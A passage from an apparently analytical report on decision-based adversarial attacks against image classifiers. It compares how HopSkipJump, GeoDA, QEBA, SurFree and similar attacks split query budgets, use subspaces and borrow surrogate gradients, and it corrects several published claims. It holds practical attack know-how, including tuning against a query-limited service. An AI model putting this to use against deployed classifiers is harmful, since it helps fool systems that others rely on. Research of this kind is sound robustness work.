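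Even within a search, few queries lower the distortion. In the fifth search of this example, the boundary lies 77% of the way from the original image to $\tilde x$. The attacker first queries the points at 50% and 75%, and neither is adversarial. The third query, at 87.5%, is adversarial and about 4% closer to the original than the old boundary point. By the fifth query, the distortion has fallen by 14%, out of a final 15.5%. The other 21 queries mostly serve the next estimate, by placing $x_b$ close enough to the boundary for the next batch to work.

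The flat stretch on a plot is therefore slightly longer than the batch. It also includes the end of one search, the query for the move and the first queries of the next search.

An update can also fail to lower the distortion, because with a noisy estimate of the normal, the move can increase the distance by more than the search reduces it. If the normal were exact and the boundary flat, every update would help until the image reached the closest point. In the fifth iteration with $B_0 = 100$, updates stop helping once $\cos\psi$ is above about 0.14, when the image is within about seven times the shortest distance (own calculation for a flat boundary). The published algorithm does not compare the new boundary point with the old one, so the attacker continues from the new point even if it is farther away. The distortion, which is measured on the best image so far, then stays flat for two batches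 or more.

If every probe in a batch gets the same label, the code from Holistic AI still averages the random directions and moves the image along the result, so the attacker has used the whole batch to choose an effectively random direction.

The final search matters for the same reason. The Holistic AI code omits it and returns the image after the last move. At the default of 50 iterations, that image is only about 1% farther away than the last boundary point, but after five iterations it would be about 10% farther (own calculation, for full moves with $r$ near zero). Comparing attacks by this code's returned images at a small budget would therefore overstate HopSkipJump's distortion.

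### Why the plateaus survive averaging

Maho and colleagues pointed out these plateaus when they introduced SurFree, which uses no queries to estimate the normal. They plotted distortion against queries for a single photograph of a lizard. The curves for HopSkipJump, GeoDA and QEBA had long flat stretches, while SurFree's fell more steadily.

The second plot is more informative, because a single photograph could be a special case. It shows the mean distortion over 350 ImageNet images for attacks on ResNet18 with up to 5,000 queries. SurFree's curve was smooth after averaging, but the other attacks' curves still had large plateaus. HopSkipJump's plateaus were larger with a first batch of 100 queries than with one of 10.

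The plateaus remain in the average over 350 images because, as Maho and colleagues explain, the attacks estimate the gradient at the same moments for every image. The schedule of batches depends only on the iteration number, so all the curves are flat together. If the updates came at different times for different images, some images would be improving at any moment, and averaging would smooth the plateaus out.

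The search threshold helps to keep the images updating at similar query counts. It is a fraction of the interval's length, so a search takes the same number of queries whether the adversarial image is near or far. Only the number of halvings in step 3 varies from image to image. A few extra halvings hardly matter next to a plateau of 200 queries, but with $B_0 = 10$ they could shift one image's updates by a large part of a batch. This may contribute to the smaller plateaus in the curve for $B_0 = 10$, although the main reason is that the batches are shorter.

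Chen and colleagues' main plots for HopSkipJump show median distance against the number of model queries, for all four datasets and for both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. Their comparison of rules for the length of the move uses the same axis. Maho and colleagues' claim that earlier papers plotted distortion against iterations is therefore incorrect for HopSkipJump.

The claim is also doubtful for the other two attacks. Elsewhere, the SurFree paper cites one figure each from the HopSkipJump, QEBA and GeoDA papers as evidence of how many queries these attacks need. The number of queries would be hard to read from those figures if they showed only iterations.

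The scale of the query axis is a more likely reason why readers might overlook HopSkipJump's plateaus. The fifth iteration's plateau takes up less than 1% of the width of an axis that runs to 25,000 queries, compared with 4.5% of the 5,000-query axis in the SurFree paper (own calculation). Later plateaus are longer, but the drops between them are usually smaller, so that part of the curve looks more like a gentle slope.

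Plots against iterations hide plateaus, and HopSkipJump's code makes it easy to produce such plots by accident. According to the code's instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the program measures the length of a run in iterations. Anyone comparing it with other attacks has to add their own query counter. The "maxnumevals" setting limits only the size of one estimation batch, though it can be mistaken for a query budget.

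### Plateaus, slow progress and floors

A distortion curve can flatten before the attack has finished. In an estimation plateau, the attacker has not yet completed the next update, and the batch size determines in advance how many queries that will take. If an attacker with $B_0 = 100$ stopped after 200 queries without a visible improvement, the run would end during the fourth iteration, however much further the distortion could fall (own calculation). A sensible stopping rule has to wait for several complete updates.

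When the plot covers many updates, slow progress appears as smaller and smaller reductions in distortion from each update. Part of the reason is geometric. Once the angle $\psi$ is down to 20 degrees, even an exact normal could lower the distortion by only another 6% on a flat boundary. The batches also grow, so each of these small gains takes more queries.

For $q$ close to 1/2, the bound on $1 - \cos\psi$ in Theorem 1 falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$, while total queries grow roughly as $t^{3/2}$. Halving the bound would therefore take about eight times as many queries (own calculation). The bound is an upper limit that assumes exact gradients, so actual convergence could be faster, or slower if the gradient estimates are noisy.

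In the 2019 experiments, the untargeted $\ell_2$ attack reduced median distortion on MNIST from 1.67 at 5,000 queries to 1.48 at 20,000, a fall of 11%. On ImageNet, median distortion fell 63% over the same range, from 2.30 to 0.84. Chen and colleagues state that HopSkipJump converged in fewer queries on MNIST and had not converged on ImageNet after 25,000. They suspect that image size and boundary smoothness account for the difference.

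A final floor is a distortion that the attack never gets below, whatever its query budget. No attack can get below the distance to the closest adversarial image, but an attack can also stop well above that distance. This can happen because it reaches a local minimum, or because it confines the perturbation to a subspace that doesn't contain the closest adversarial image.

Chen and colleagues start targeted attacks from an arbitrary image of the target class and warn that this may trap the attack in a bad local minimum. In their ImageNet results, the median distortion of the targeted $\ell_2$ attack was 72 at 1,000 queries, 39 at 5,000 and 11 at 20,000. The last figure is still far above the 0.96 they cite for a targeted white-box attack, but distortion was falling quickly, so slow progress seems a likelier explanation than a local minimum for the typical image.

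Maho and colleagues report a similar problem with QEBA in the untargeted setting. The adversarial image often keeps the label of its random starting point, and they conclude that the attack sometimes ends in a local minimum far from the best solution. In one example, a photograph of a chickadee, QEBA's image was still labeled "stingray" after 1,000 queries, at a distance of 20.8. SurFree's image was labeled "American dipper", another small bird, at a distance of 0.9.

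This example shows that a poor starting point hurts the attack, but it does not show that distortion has a floor. QEBA's distortion was 60.6 after 100 queries and 33.7 after 500, so it was still falling at 1,000. To establish a floor, the run would have to continue through many more updates until the distortion leveled off. Restarting from a different adversarial image would then help identify the cause. If the new run ended at a much smaller distance, the first run had ended in a local minimum.

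## Dividing a fixed budget among estimates

An attacker with a fixed budget has to decide how many queries to use for each estimate of the normal. A larger batch of queries gives a more accurate direction but leaves room for fewer updates. Suppose each update needs 27 queries besides the batch, as in HopSkipJump on a 224 by 224 colour image. With 1,000 queries, the attacker can make two updates from batches of 473, whose estimates have a cosine of about 0.045 with the true normal, or twenty updates from batches of 23, with a cosine of about 0.010 (own calculation for a flat boundary).

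Recent attacks involve the same choice. The attack in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) perturbs a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels, but still estimates a normal from a batch of random probes in each iteration. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), attacks of this type, including the later Bounce and TtBA, typically still need many queries for their estimates.

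### GeoDA starts again from the original image

GeoDA uses the same estimate as HopSkipJump but moves differently. For $\ell_2$ distance, the algorithm of Rahmati and colleagues has four steps:

1. Choose the number of iterations $T$ and the batch sizes $N_1, \dots, N_T$, and find a first boundary point $x_0$.
2. In iteration $t$, submit $N_t$ queries around the boundary point $x_{t-1}$ and compute the estimated normal $\hat g_t$, scaled to length 1.
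3. Return to the original image $x_o$ and search outward along $\hat g_t$ for the smallest distance $r_t$ at which the label changes. The new boundary point is $x_t = x_o + r_t \hat g_t$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until iteration $T$ is complete, and return $x_T$.

The attacker uses the old boundary point only to choose where to take the next estimate, and none of the old perturbation carries over into the new one. So on a flat boundary, the distance after an iteration is the shortest distance to the boundary divided by the cosine of the angle between the latest estimate and the true gradient, regardless of how good the earlier estimates were.

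HopSkipJump, by contrast, adds its estimates together. Because its moves have length $d/\sqrt{t}$, every estimate and the starting direction have equal weight in the final perturbation (this report's own derivation, assuming full moves and nearly perpendicular estimates). The table shows how far each attack would be from the original image after 1,000 estimation queries, as a multiple of the shortest distance. These figures are this report's own calculation for a flat boundary, a 224 by 224 colour image and a random starting direction, excluding the queries for searches and moves.

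| Division of 1,000 queries | GeoDA | HopSkipJump's moves |
|---|---|---|
| One batch of 1,000 | 15 | 21 |
| Five batches of 200 | 34 | 17 |
| Five growing batches, the last of 353 | 26 | 17 |

For HopSkipJump, five noisy estimates together are about as useful as one accurate estimate. In GeoDA only the last batch counts, so on a flat boundary the attacker should put every query into a single estimate. Dividing the budget in GeoDA can help only if the boundary is curved.

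Rahmati and colleagues suggest reusing earlier estimates, either by averaging them with the new one or by drawing new probes more often along the previous estimate. In both cases, recent estimates should count for more. TtBA also combines the current perturbation with the estimated normal. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) similarly argues for momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. This can make an attack converge faster even if its gradient estimates are no more accurate.

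### Convergence on a curved boundary

Let $r$ be the distance from the original image to the closest boundary point, and suppose the boundary bends no more sharply than a sphere of radius $R$, with $R$ larger than $r$. Theorem 1 of the GeoDA paper states that, with exact normals, the attack converges to $r$ at a linear rate:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{r_{t+1} - r}{r_t - r} = \lambda < 1 .$$

Near the end, each iteration thus multiplies the excess distance by the same factor $\lambda$.

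The proof treats the boundary as part of a circle. Let $\theta_t$ be the angle at the original image between the current boundary point and the closest one. The attacker moves in the direction of the normal at the current point, so by the law of sines the next angle satisfies $\sin\theta_{t+1} = (r_t/R)\sin\theta_t$. Near the end, $r_t$ is smaller than $R$, so the angle shrinks at each step.

For small angles, the excess distance is proportional to the square of the angle, which gives $\lambda = (r/R)^2$ (own derivation). The published proof arrives at a different value,

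$$\lambda = \frac{r^2(R - r)}{R^2(R + r)},$$

which never exceeds about 0.09. The difference appears to come from one step that places the centre of the circle at distance $R + r$ from the original image, where the rest of the argument requires $R - r$. Convergence holds with either formula, but the speed does not. If $R$ is twice $r$, the excess shrinks to a quarter in each iteration, whereas the published formula gives a twelfth.

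### Why the batches should grow

With a finite budget, each estimate is noisy, and the attacker has to decide where noise does the least harm. Each iteration shrinks the errors from earlier iterations by the factor $\lambda$, so an early error matters less than one in the last iteration, which stays in the result at full size.

Rahmati and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem. They bound the noise from iteration $i$ by a constant times $r_i/\sqrt{N_i}$. After the remaining iterations, its contribution to the final error is proportional to $\lambda^{T-i} r_i/\sqrt{N_i}$. The attacker chooses the batch sizes that minimise

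$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{\lambda^{-i} r_i}{\sqrt{N_i}} \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{T} N_i \le N .$$

At the minimum, one more query must reduce the error by the same amount in every batch. The benefit of one more query in batch $i$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-i} r_i N_i^{-3/2}$, so $N_i$ must be proportional to $(\lambda^{-i} r_i)^{2/3}$. If $r_i$ hardly changes between iterations, it drops out, and the result is

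$$N_t^* \approx \frac{\lambda^{-2t/3}}{\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lambda^{-2i/3}}\, N .$$

Each batch is then $\lambda^{-2/3}$ times as large as the one before. Rahmati and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.6$, which makes the factor about 1.41.

GeoDA's rule splits 1,000 estimation queries over five iterations into batches of about 90, 127, 179, 251 and 353 (own calculation), so the last estimation plateau takes 35% of the budget. This share never falls below 29%, however long the run. With HopSkipJump's $\sqrt{t}$ schedule, the last of five batches takes 27% of the estimation queries, and the share keeps falling as the run continues. With 20,000 estimation queries, GeoDA's last plateau would last about 5,800 queries in a run of 14 iterations, compared with about 650 for HopSkipJump at the same budget.

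The assumption that $r_i$ hardly changes is doubtful for small budgets. Early in a run, the distortion is many times the shortest distance and can fall steeply. If each iteration multiplies it by $\lambda$, then $\lambda^{-i}$ and $r_i$ cancel, and the same derivation gives equal batches (own calculation). The geometric rule therefore follows from the theory only near the end of a long run. Growing batches can be justified separately for GeoDA, where each new estimate replaces the last, so the final one should be the most accurate.

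The formula also requires the attacker to know the total budget in advance. Rahmati and colleagues relax this by aiming for a first batch of 70 queries and solving for the number of iterations. For budgets of 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries, the solutions are 5.6, 10.0 and 14.0 (own calculation), which round to the 6, 10 and 14 iterations they report.

An attacker who does not know the budget could use 70 queries for the first estimate, then 98, 138, 194, 273, 384 and so on until the service stops answering. The risk is being cut off partway through an estimate. If the service blocked the attacker after 1,000 estimation queries, about 225 of them would have gone into a sixth estimate that never produced an update.

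### Testing the division

In 2020, Rahmati and colleagues tested the rule on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. They first ran GeoDA with different values of $\lambda$ on ten images kept out of the main evaluation. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, nearly all queries go to the last iteration, and at $\lambda = 1$ every iteration gets the same number. The attack did worst near these two extremes, so they chose $\lambda = 0.6$.

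They then compared three divisions. The growing batches did best, the uniform split came second, and a single iteration did worst. They plotted the results as curves and did not report the distances as numbers.

The single iteration gives a poor result, whereas it would do well if the boundary were flat. A long batch gives an accurate estimate of the normal at the first boundary point, but that point is far from the original image, and the normal there may differ considerably from the normal at the closest point. By Rahmati and colleagues' error bound, even an exact normal would leave $\lambda$ times the original excess after one iteration.

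The tuned value of 0.6 should not be read as a measurement of curvature. With $\lambda = (r/R)^2$, it would imply a strongly curved boundary, with $R$ only 1.3 times the shortest distance. With the published formula, no boundary could produce it. The tuned value probably also compensates for the changing $r_i$ and other simplifications in the theory. Ten images are enough to rule out extreme values, but not to show whether 0.5 or 0.7 would have worked just as well.

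### qFool's adaptive batches

The attacker can also let the results determine the length of each batch. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) introduced such a rule in qFool, a predecessor of GeoDA. For untargeted attacks, qFool uses the same loop and also searches outward from the original image along each estimate. For targeted attacks, where the target class may be far away, qFool does not treat the boundary as flat. It steps slightly off the boundary and searches back towards the original, much as HopSkipJump does.

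Each qFool batch starts with a small group of probes. The attacker estimates the normal, searches along it and notes the gain per query. Then the attacker adds another group, recomputes the estimate from all the probes so far and searches again. When the gain per query falls below a threshold, the attacker moves to the new boundary point and starts a new batch there. (The printed pseudocode has this comparison the wrong way round, judging by the explanation in the text.)

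The repeated searches can reduce distortion while a batch is still growing. On a flat boundary, doubling a small batch brings the image about 29% closer (own calculation). qFool gets this improvement as soon as the added probes are finished, whereas GeoDA would get it only at the end of the batch. Each group requires an extra binary search, so the groups cannot be too small. The pseudocode counts only the probes against the budget, not these searches.

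Liu and colleagues ran the rule with 10,000 queries on 250 ImageNet images. No image needed more than four iterations, and over 30% needed only two. The last iteration used most of the queries in every group of images. So a rule that does not involve $\lambda$ also led to small early batches and a large final one. Liu and colleagues explain that the early iterations, which use few queries, bring the starting point closer to the best adversarial image, where the boundary is flatter and the estimate more useful.

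They did not compare the adaptive rule with a fixed schedule. The closest available test is in the GeoDA paper, which reports median $\ell_2$ distances for qFool and for GeoDA without dimension reduction:

| Queries | qFool | Iterations | GeoDA | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.05 | 3 | 11.76 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 7.52 | 3 | 3.35 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 1.12 | 3 | 1.06 | 14 |

GeoDA's larger number of batches gave it a clear advantage at the two smaller budgets, but the difference almost disappeared at 20,000 queries. Other details of the two attacks may also have contributed. A table in the appendix lists the same three GeoDA distances for the same network at 500, 2,000 and 10,000 queries, so the query counts in either that table or the main one must be wrong. If the main table is wrong, GeoDA's advantage is larger than it appears here.

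### Why HopSkipJump is less sensitive

For HopSkipJump, batch size seems to matter much less. In 2021, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiplied all of its default batch sizes by factors from 1 to 5, using a classifier with deterministic answers. Larger batches gave better results per iteration, as expected from more accurate estimates, but the curves of distortion against total queries looked the same for every factor.

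This result occurs because the estimates are added together. If the normal is the same at every boundary point, averaging five batches of 100 gives the same information as one batch of 500. In that case, the accuracy of the sum depends on the total number of estimation queries, not on how the attacker divides them. More updates only increase the overhead of searches and moves.

The next table shows the size of this effect, assuming a flat boundary, constant batches, equal weights and 27 extra queries per update (own calculation). The last column compares the cosine of the final perturbation with the cosine the attacker would get if searches and moves used no queries.

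| Batch size | Share of queries spent on estimates | Relative cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 0.97 |
| 100 | 79% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 27% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.19 |

For batch sizes between 100 and 500, the cosine changes by less than 10%, which would be hard to see on a plot of distortion. Below 100, it falls quickly. A shorter binary search would move this decline to smaller batches but could not prevent it, because each update needs at least a few queries.

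Curvature, by contrast, favors smaller batches. If the normal changes from one boundary point to the next, old estimates become less accurate and the attacker benefits from updating more often. The best batch size should therefore keep the overhead low while still allowing enough updates to follow the boundary.

The 2021 experiment covers only part of this range. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested no batches smaller than the default, and they used MNIST and CIFAR-10, where estimates are much more accurate than on large photographs. With a batch of 500, the expected cosine is 0.31 on a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.05 on a 224 by 224 colour image (own calculation for a flat boundary). The result may still hold for large images, but the experiment does not show that it does.

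### From insensitivity to zero

Maho and colleagues use this insensitivity to motivate SurFree. They state that the number of queries per estimate does not affect how fast HopSkipJump converges, because smaller batches reduce the distortion by less but more often. They conclude that the attacker can use no queries on estimates, in the hope that testing more directions will lower the distortion faster.

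The conclusion does not follow. If batch size had no effect at any value, an attack with no estimates would converge as fast as one with batches of 100, and its only advantage would be shorter plateaus. A lack of effect within a certain range is weak evidence about batch sizes outside that range. A flat stretch would also be expected around an optimum, where moderate changes in either direction make little difference.

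Maho and colleagues' HopSkipJump runs extend the range down to first batches of 10. They don't include smaller first batches, where the overhead calculation suggests that the losses become severe.

Experiments on a related attack support the same conclusion. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) searches for the direction from the original image in which the boundary is closest. It makes $Q$ small random changes to the current direction and submits one query for each, at the current distance to the boundary. The label shows whether the boundary is nearer or farther in the changed direction. The attack combines the $Q$ labels into one update, then measures the new distance by binary search.

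When Cheng and colleagues varied $Q$, the attack ended at about the same distortion, but small values delayed convergence. They settled on 200. The choice of $Q$ can therefore matter a great deal to an attacker with few queries, even though it has little effect on the final distortion. Their convergence bound also favours large batches. Apart from constants, it is the sum of $\sqrt{D/T}$ and $D/\sqrt{Q}$, and more iterations reduce only the first term. This is an upper limit, and the experiments suggest that it overstates how much small batches worsen the final distortion.

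Using no queries to estimate the gradient also differs in kind from using a few. HopSkipJump with one query per batch still has a random direction whose sign is more likely to be right than wrong. Without that query it has no direction to move in, so the attacker must add another procedure to choose one. SurFree does this by testing candidate images that would immediately lower the distortion if they were adversarial. Whether this is a better use of queries depends on how often those tests succeed, which experiments on HopSkipJump's batch size cannot measure.

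## Making the estimate cheaper with fewer dimensions and prior knowledge

An attacker can improve a gradient estimate without using more queries per batch by ruling out some directions in advance. The span of the remaining directions must still contain much of the boundary normal. To choose these directions, the attacker needs prior knowledge, such as that gradients vary smoothly across a photograph, or access to another classifier's gradients.

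### When a subspace helps

In QEBA, the attacker runs HopSkipJump but draws every probe from a subspace. Suppose the subspace has $n$ dimensions and the whole image has $m$ (the $D$ of earlier sections). Let $\rho$ be the share of the gradient's length that lies in the subspace, meaning the length of its projection divided by its full length. Within the subspace, the attacker faces the same estimation problem as before, with $n$ dimensions instead of $m$. Li and colleagues prove that, as the step size approaches zero, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

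$$c\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}},$$

where $c$ is about 0.8 for large $n$. In the full space, the cosine is $c\sqrt{B/m}$. The subspace therefore gives a better estimate only if

$$\rho > \sqrt{\frac{n}{m}} .$$

A subspace chosen at random has $\rho \approx \sqrt{n/m}$, so using it doesn't improve the estimate. The attacker has to choose one that contains more of the gradient than a random subspace of the same dimension would.

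Li and colleagues give an example with $B = 100$, $n = m/16$ and $\rho = 0.5$, where the value of $\rho$ comes from their experiments. This subspace helps because $\rho$ is above the threshold of 0.25. They put the expected cosine at around 0.06, compared with 0.02 in the full space, but their formula gives a lower value for the subspace. For a 224 by 224 colour image, $n$ is 9,408, and the cosine is 0.041 with $c \approx 0.8$, or 0.052 with $c = 1$, the upper limit in the theorem. With $c \approx 0.8$, a cosine of 0.06 would require $\rho$ to be about 0.73 (own calculation). The subspace therefore doubles the cosine in this example instead of tripling it. Doubling the cosine in the full space would require a batch four times as large.

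However, no batch can raise the cosine above $\rho$, because the estimate has no component outside the subspace. With the same $n$ and $\rho$, sampling in the subspace gives a better estimate than sampling in the full space for batches of up to about 59,000 queries, where both have a cosine of 0.45 (own calculation for random probes and a flat boundary). Practical batches are far smaller.

The subspace also makes the estimate less sensitive to how far $x_b$ is from the boundary. In the same example, a typical probe moves twice as far along the normal, so $x_b$ can be twice as far from the boundary for the same loss of accuracy. Curvature may have the opposite effect. Fawzi et al. and Paiton et al. found that the boundary curves most in the directions that adversarial perturbations use, and a good subspace contains many of these directions.

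### QEBA's three subspaces

Li and colleagues tested three ways of choosing 9,408 dimensions. In QEBA-S, the attacker draws a random 56 by 56 colour image and interpolates it to 224 by 224, making each new pixel a weighted average of nearby values. This assumes that the gradient is similar at neighbouring pixels. The theorem requires perpendicular basis vectors, but the enlarged pixels overlap, so it applies only approximately.

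QEBA-F uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. The attacker keeps only the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction, assuming they carry most of the gradient.

For QEBA-I, Li and colleagues computed gradients on 280,000 images, averaged them over five ImageNet networks, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these gradients vary most. These networks do not need to share the target's training data, but their gradients must lie in roughly the same subspace as the target's.

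In 2020, Li and colleagues compared all three with HopSkipJump in targeted attacks on ResNet-18, using 50 pairs of ImageNet images and batches of 100 probes. The table shows the share of images for which the mean squared error fell below 0.001, or an $\ell_2$ distance of about 12.3 (own conversion).

| Queries | HopSkipJump | QEBA-S | QEBA-F | QEBA-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
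| 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

With only 50 pairs, each pair accounts for two percentage points, so the experiment cannot rank the three subspaces. QEBA's advantage over HopSkipJump is much larger. At 20,000 queries and a stricter limit of 0.0001 (a distance of about 3.9), HopSkipJump succeeded on 28% of the images and the QEBA variants on 66% to 70%. Li and colleagues suspect that QEBA-I did not beat the simpler methods because 280,000 images are too few to find the best directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

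A subspace also improved results in more recent experiments. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (December 2025) tests its attack, ARS-OPT, on 1,000 ImageNet images with and without a subspace of 3 × 56 × 56 dimensions. In untargeted attacks on the Inception-v4 network, the subspace reduced mean distortion from 46.6 to 25.0 at 2,000 queries and from 9.3 to 3.9 at 10,000. It also helped against Swin Transformer, which has a very different architecture.

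### What confinement costs

The closest adversarial image may lie outside the subspace. If the boundary is flat and the shortest distance to it is $r$, the shortest perturbation within the subspace has length $r/\rho$ (own derivation). With $\rho = 0.5$, a search restricted to the subspace therefore cannot reduce the distortion below $2r$.

This limit hardly matters to an attacker with few queries. A search along a single 100-query estimate from the subspace would reach a flat boundary at about 24 times the shortest distance, compared with 49 times for a full-space estimate (own calculation). Both distances are far above a floor of twice the shortest distance.

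At the budgets tested, the subspace's higher distortion floor is mostly a theoretical drawback. If the floor mattered in practice, the subspace's advantage should shrink as the budget grows and eventually reverse. In 2020, Rahmati and colleagues ran GeoDA on ResNet-50 with and without a low-frequency subspace. The subspace reduced median $\ell_2$ distortion from 11.76 to 8.16 at 1,000 queries, but only from 1.06 to 1.01 at 20,000. The gain did not shrink for $\ell_\infty$ distance, where the median at 20,000 queries was 0.003 with the subspace and 0.009 without it. The 2025 results for ARS-OPT show no floor either. In targeted attacks on Inception-v4, the subspace reduced distortion by 10% at 2,000 queries and by 42% at 20,000.

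A subspace also helps an attacker who doesn't estimate the gradient. The cosine between the normal and a random direction is typically $\rho/\sqrt{n}$ if the direction is drawn from the subspace and $1/\sqrt{m}$ if it is drawn from the full space, so the condition $\rho > \sqrt{n/m}$ is the same (own derivation). SurFree tests random directions without estimating the normal, and Maho and colleagues compared several ways of drawing them. The table gives mean distortion over 350 ImageNet images in their 2020 experiments on ResNet18.

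| Where the directions come from | Share of dimensions | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 27.23 | 17.20 |
| DCT of the whole image | 50% | 26.50 | 15.35 |
| DCT of the whole image | 25% | 32.08 | 21.23 |
| DCT of 8 × 8 blocks | 50% | 19.49 | 10.69 |
| DCT of 8 × 8 blocks | 25% | 18.26 | 9.93 |
| DCT of 8 × 8 blocks, shaped | 50% | 17.38 | 10.22 |
| DCT of 8 × 8 blocks, shaped | 25% | 18.20 | 10.61 |

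In the block version, which JPEG compression also uses, the attacker transforms each square of 8 by 8 pixels separately. Keeping half of the resulting frequencies reduced distortion at 1,000 queries by 38% compared with working directly on pixels. Keeping half of the frequencies from the whole-image transform reduced it by only 11%, so the choice of subspace mattered more than its size. Maho and colleagues attribute the difference to the block transform's better balance between locating a pattern in the image and separating its frequencies.

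They also state that keeping 25% of the dimensions always gave a larger distortion than keeping 50%. This is true for the whole-image transform, but the unshaped block directions gave a smaller distortion with 25% at both budgets.

The poor result for a quarter of the whole-image frequencies is hard to explain. A higher distortion floor is an unlikely cause, because this version was already behind after 100 queries, when distortion was still far above the floor. On a flat boundary, the result would mean that these frequencies contain less than half of the normal's length. Yet Li and colleagues report a share of 0.5 for only a sixteenth of the dimensions. The networks are similar, so the difference may come from how the two programs select or scale the frequencies.

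The shaped versions also use the photograph itself, multiplying each random coefficient by the hyperbolic tangent of the photograph's coefficient at that frequency. This concentrates the perturbation where the image already has detail, which also makes it less visible. Shaping gave the lowest distortion at 100 queries, but its advantage over unshaped directions was gone by 1,000 queries.

### Smoothing the probes around edges

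Interpolation smooths probes equally everywhere, but gradients can change sharply at an object's edge. In *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) found on 50 ImageNet images that the more two adjacent pixels differed in value, the less often their gradients had the same sign.

Their attack, DBA-GP, therefore smooths each probe with a joint bilateral filter. The filter replaces each value in the probe with a weighted average of its neighbours. A neighbour at distance $s$ whose pixel in a guide image differs by $v$ gets the weight

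$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{s^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_r^2}\right),$$

so the filter smooths within a uniform area but hardly at all across an edge. On ImageNet, $\sigma_s$ is 8 pixels and $\sigma_r$ is 32/255. The text uses the original photograph as the guide, whereas the pseudocode uses the current adversarial image. Early in a targeted attack these are different pictures with different edges, so the choice could matter.

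DBA-GP also uses earlier gradient estimates. From the last five iterations, it selects those that came from nearby images and have a cosine similarity above 0.1 with the new estimate. If there are any, it subtracts their normalised sum from twice the normalised new estimate. The reasoning is that the attack has already moved as far as it usefully can in the old direction. When Liu, Huang and colleagues added recent estimates to the new one instead, the attack on MNIST became worse. In HopSkipJump, the perturbation already contains the earlier estimates, so adding them again gives little new information.

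In the MNIST experiment, smoothing and the subtraction rule each helped separately and worked best together. This is weak evidence of how the subtraction rule would perform on large photographs. Two independent 100-query estimates of the same normal have an expected cosine of about 0.075 on an MNIST image, close to the rule's threshold, but only about 0.0004 on a 224 by 224 colour image (own calculation, assuming unsmoothed probes and a flat boundary). Without smoothing, the rule would almost never apply to the larger image.

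In 2023 tests on ImageNet, the complete attack had a lower mean squared error than QEBA and HopSkipJump. In targeted attacks on ResNet50 over 50 image pairs, its error after 3,000 queries was 0.0056, compared with 0.0112 for QEBA and 0.0143 for HopSkipJump. On an adversarially trained network, its error after 5,000 queries was 0.0205, compared with 0.0427 for QEBA and 0.0634 for HopSkipJump.

### Borrowing a direction from another model

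A surrogate model can supply a specific direction instead of a whole subspace. In GeoDA, the attacker computes the boundary normal $g$ of a surrogate model and draws more of the probes' variation along it. The probes follow a normal distribution with covariance

$$\Sigma = \beta I + (1-\beta)\, g g^T ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1$ the attacker ignores $g$, and with $\beta$ near 0 almost all of the variation is along $g$. If $w$ is the target's true normal, the average of the signed probes approaches a vector in the direction of

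$$\beta w + (1-\beta)(g \cdot w)\, g .$$

The labels determine the sign of $g \cdot w$, so the method works equally well if $g$ points the wrong way. It only requires that $g$ not be almost perpendicular to $w$.

On a large image, even a rough match between $g$ and the true normal $w$ can save many queries. Suppose their cosine is 0.2 and $\beta$ is $1/m$, which gives $g$ about as much variation as all the other directions together. A batch of 100 queries then produces an estimate with a cosine of about 0.2, which would take about 10,000 queries without $g$. If $g$ is instead perpendicular to $w$, using it lowers the cosine of the estimate only from 0.021 to 0.015 (own calculation for a 224 by 224 colour image and a flat boundary).

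The prior does more harm when the query budget allows large batches. With this $\beta$, the cosine would stay near 0.2 no matter how many queries the attacker used, but with 79,000 unbiased probes it would reach 0.5. The attacker should therefore rely less on the surrogate model as the batch grows.

Rahmati and colleagues obtained $g$ from ResNet-34 and attacked ResNet-50, and their curves show a clear improvement. This is a favourable case because the two networks belong to the same family.

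*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) introduces SQBA, an attack that uses a surrogate model's gradients directly. The attacker starts from an adversarial example built with the surrogate's gradient. In each iteration, the attacker computes several surrogate gradients at points along the line from the original image, then uses queries to find the one that brings the adversarial image closest to the original while keeping it adversarial. This stage needs no estimation batch. When the useful step along these gradients becomes small, the attacker switches to HopSkipJump's estimate, with batches of $10\sqrt{t+1}$ probes.

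Park and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the perturbation's length was at most a tenth of the image's length. Against the ImageNet network VGG-16, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate model, SQBA succeeded on 65.5% of images within 100 queries and 80.9% within 1,000. HopSkipJump's rates were 2.2% and 40.8%. Most of SQBA's successes came in the first 100 queries, before random probes could contribute much.

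SQBA's advantage over HopSkipJump almost disappeared when the target was adversarially trained. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Park and colleagues measured success rates of 22.5% for SQBA and 22.1% for HopSkipJump at 1,000 queries. With ordinary training and the same surrogate architecture, the rates were 79.2% and 60.5%. They acknowledge that SQBA performs worse when the surrogate's gradients disagree with the target's. Testing each gradient on the target lets the attacker reject harmful steps, but it doesn't make a poor gradient useful.

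### Estimating how the distance changes with direction

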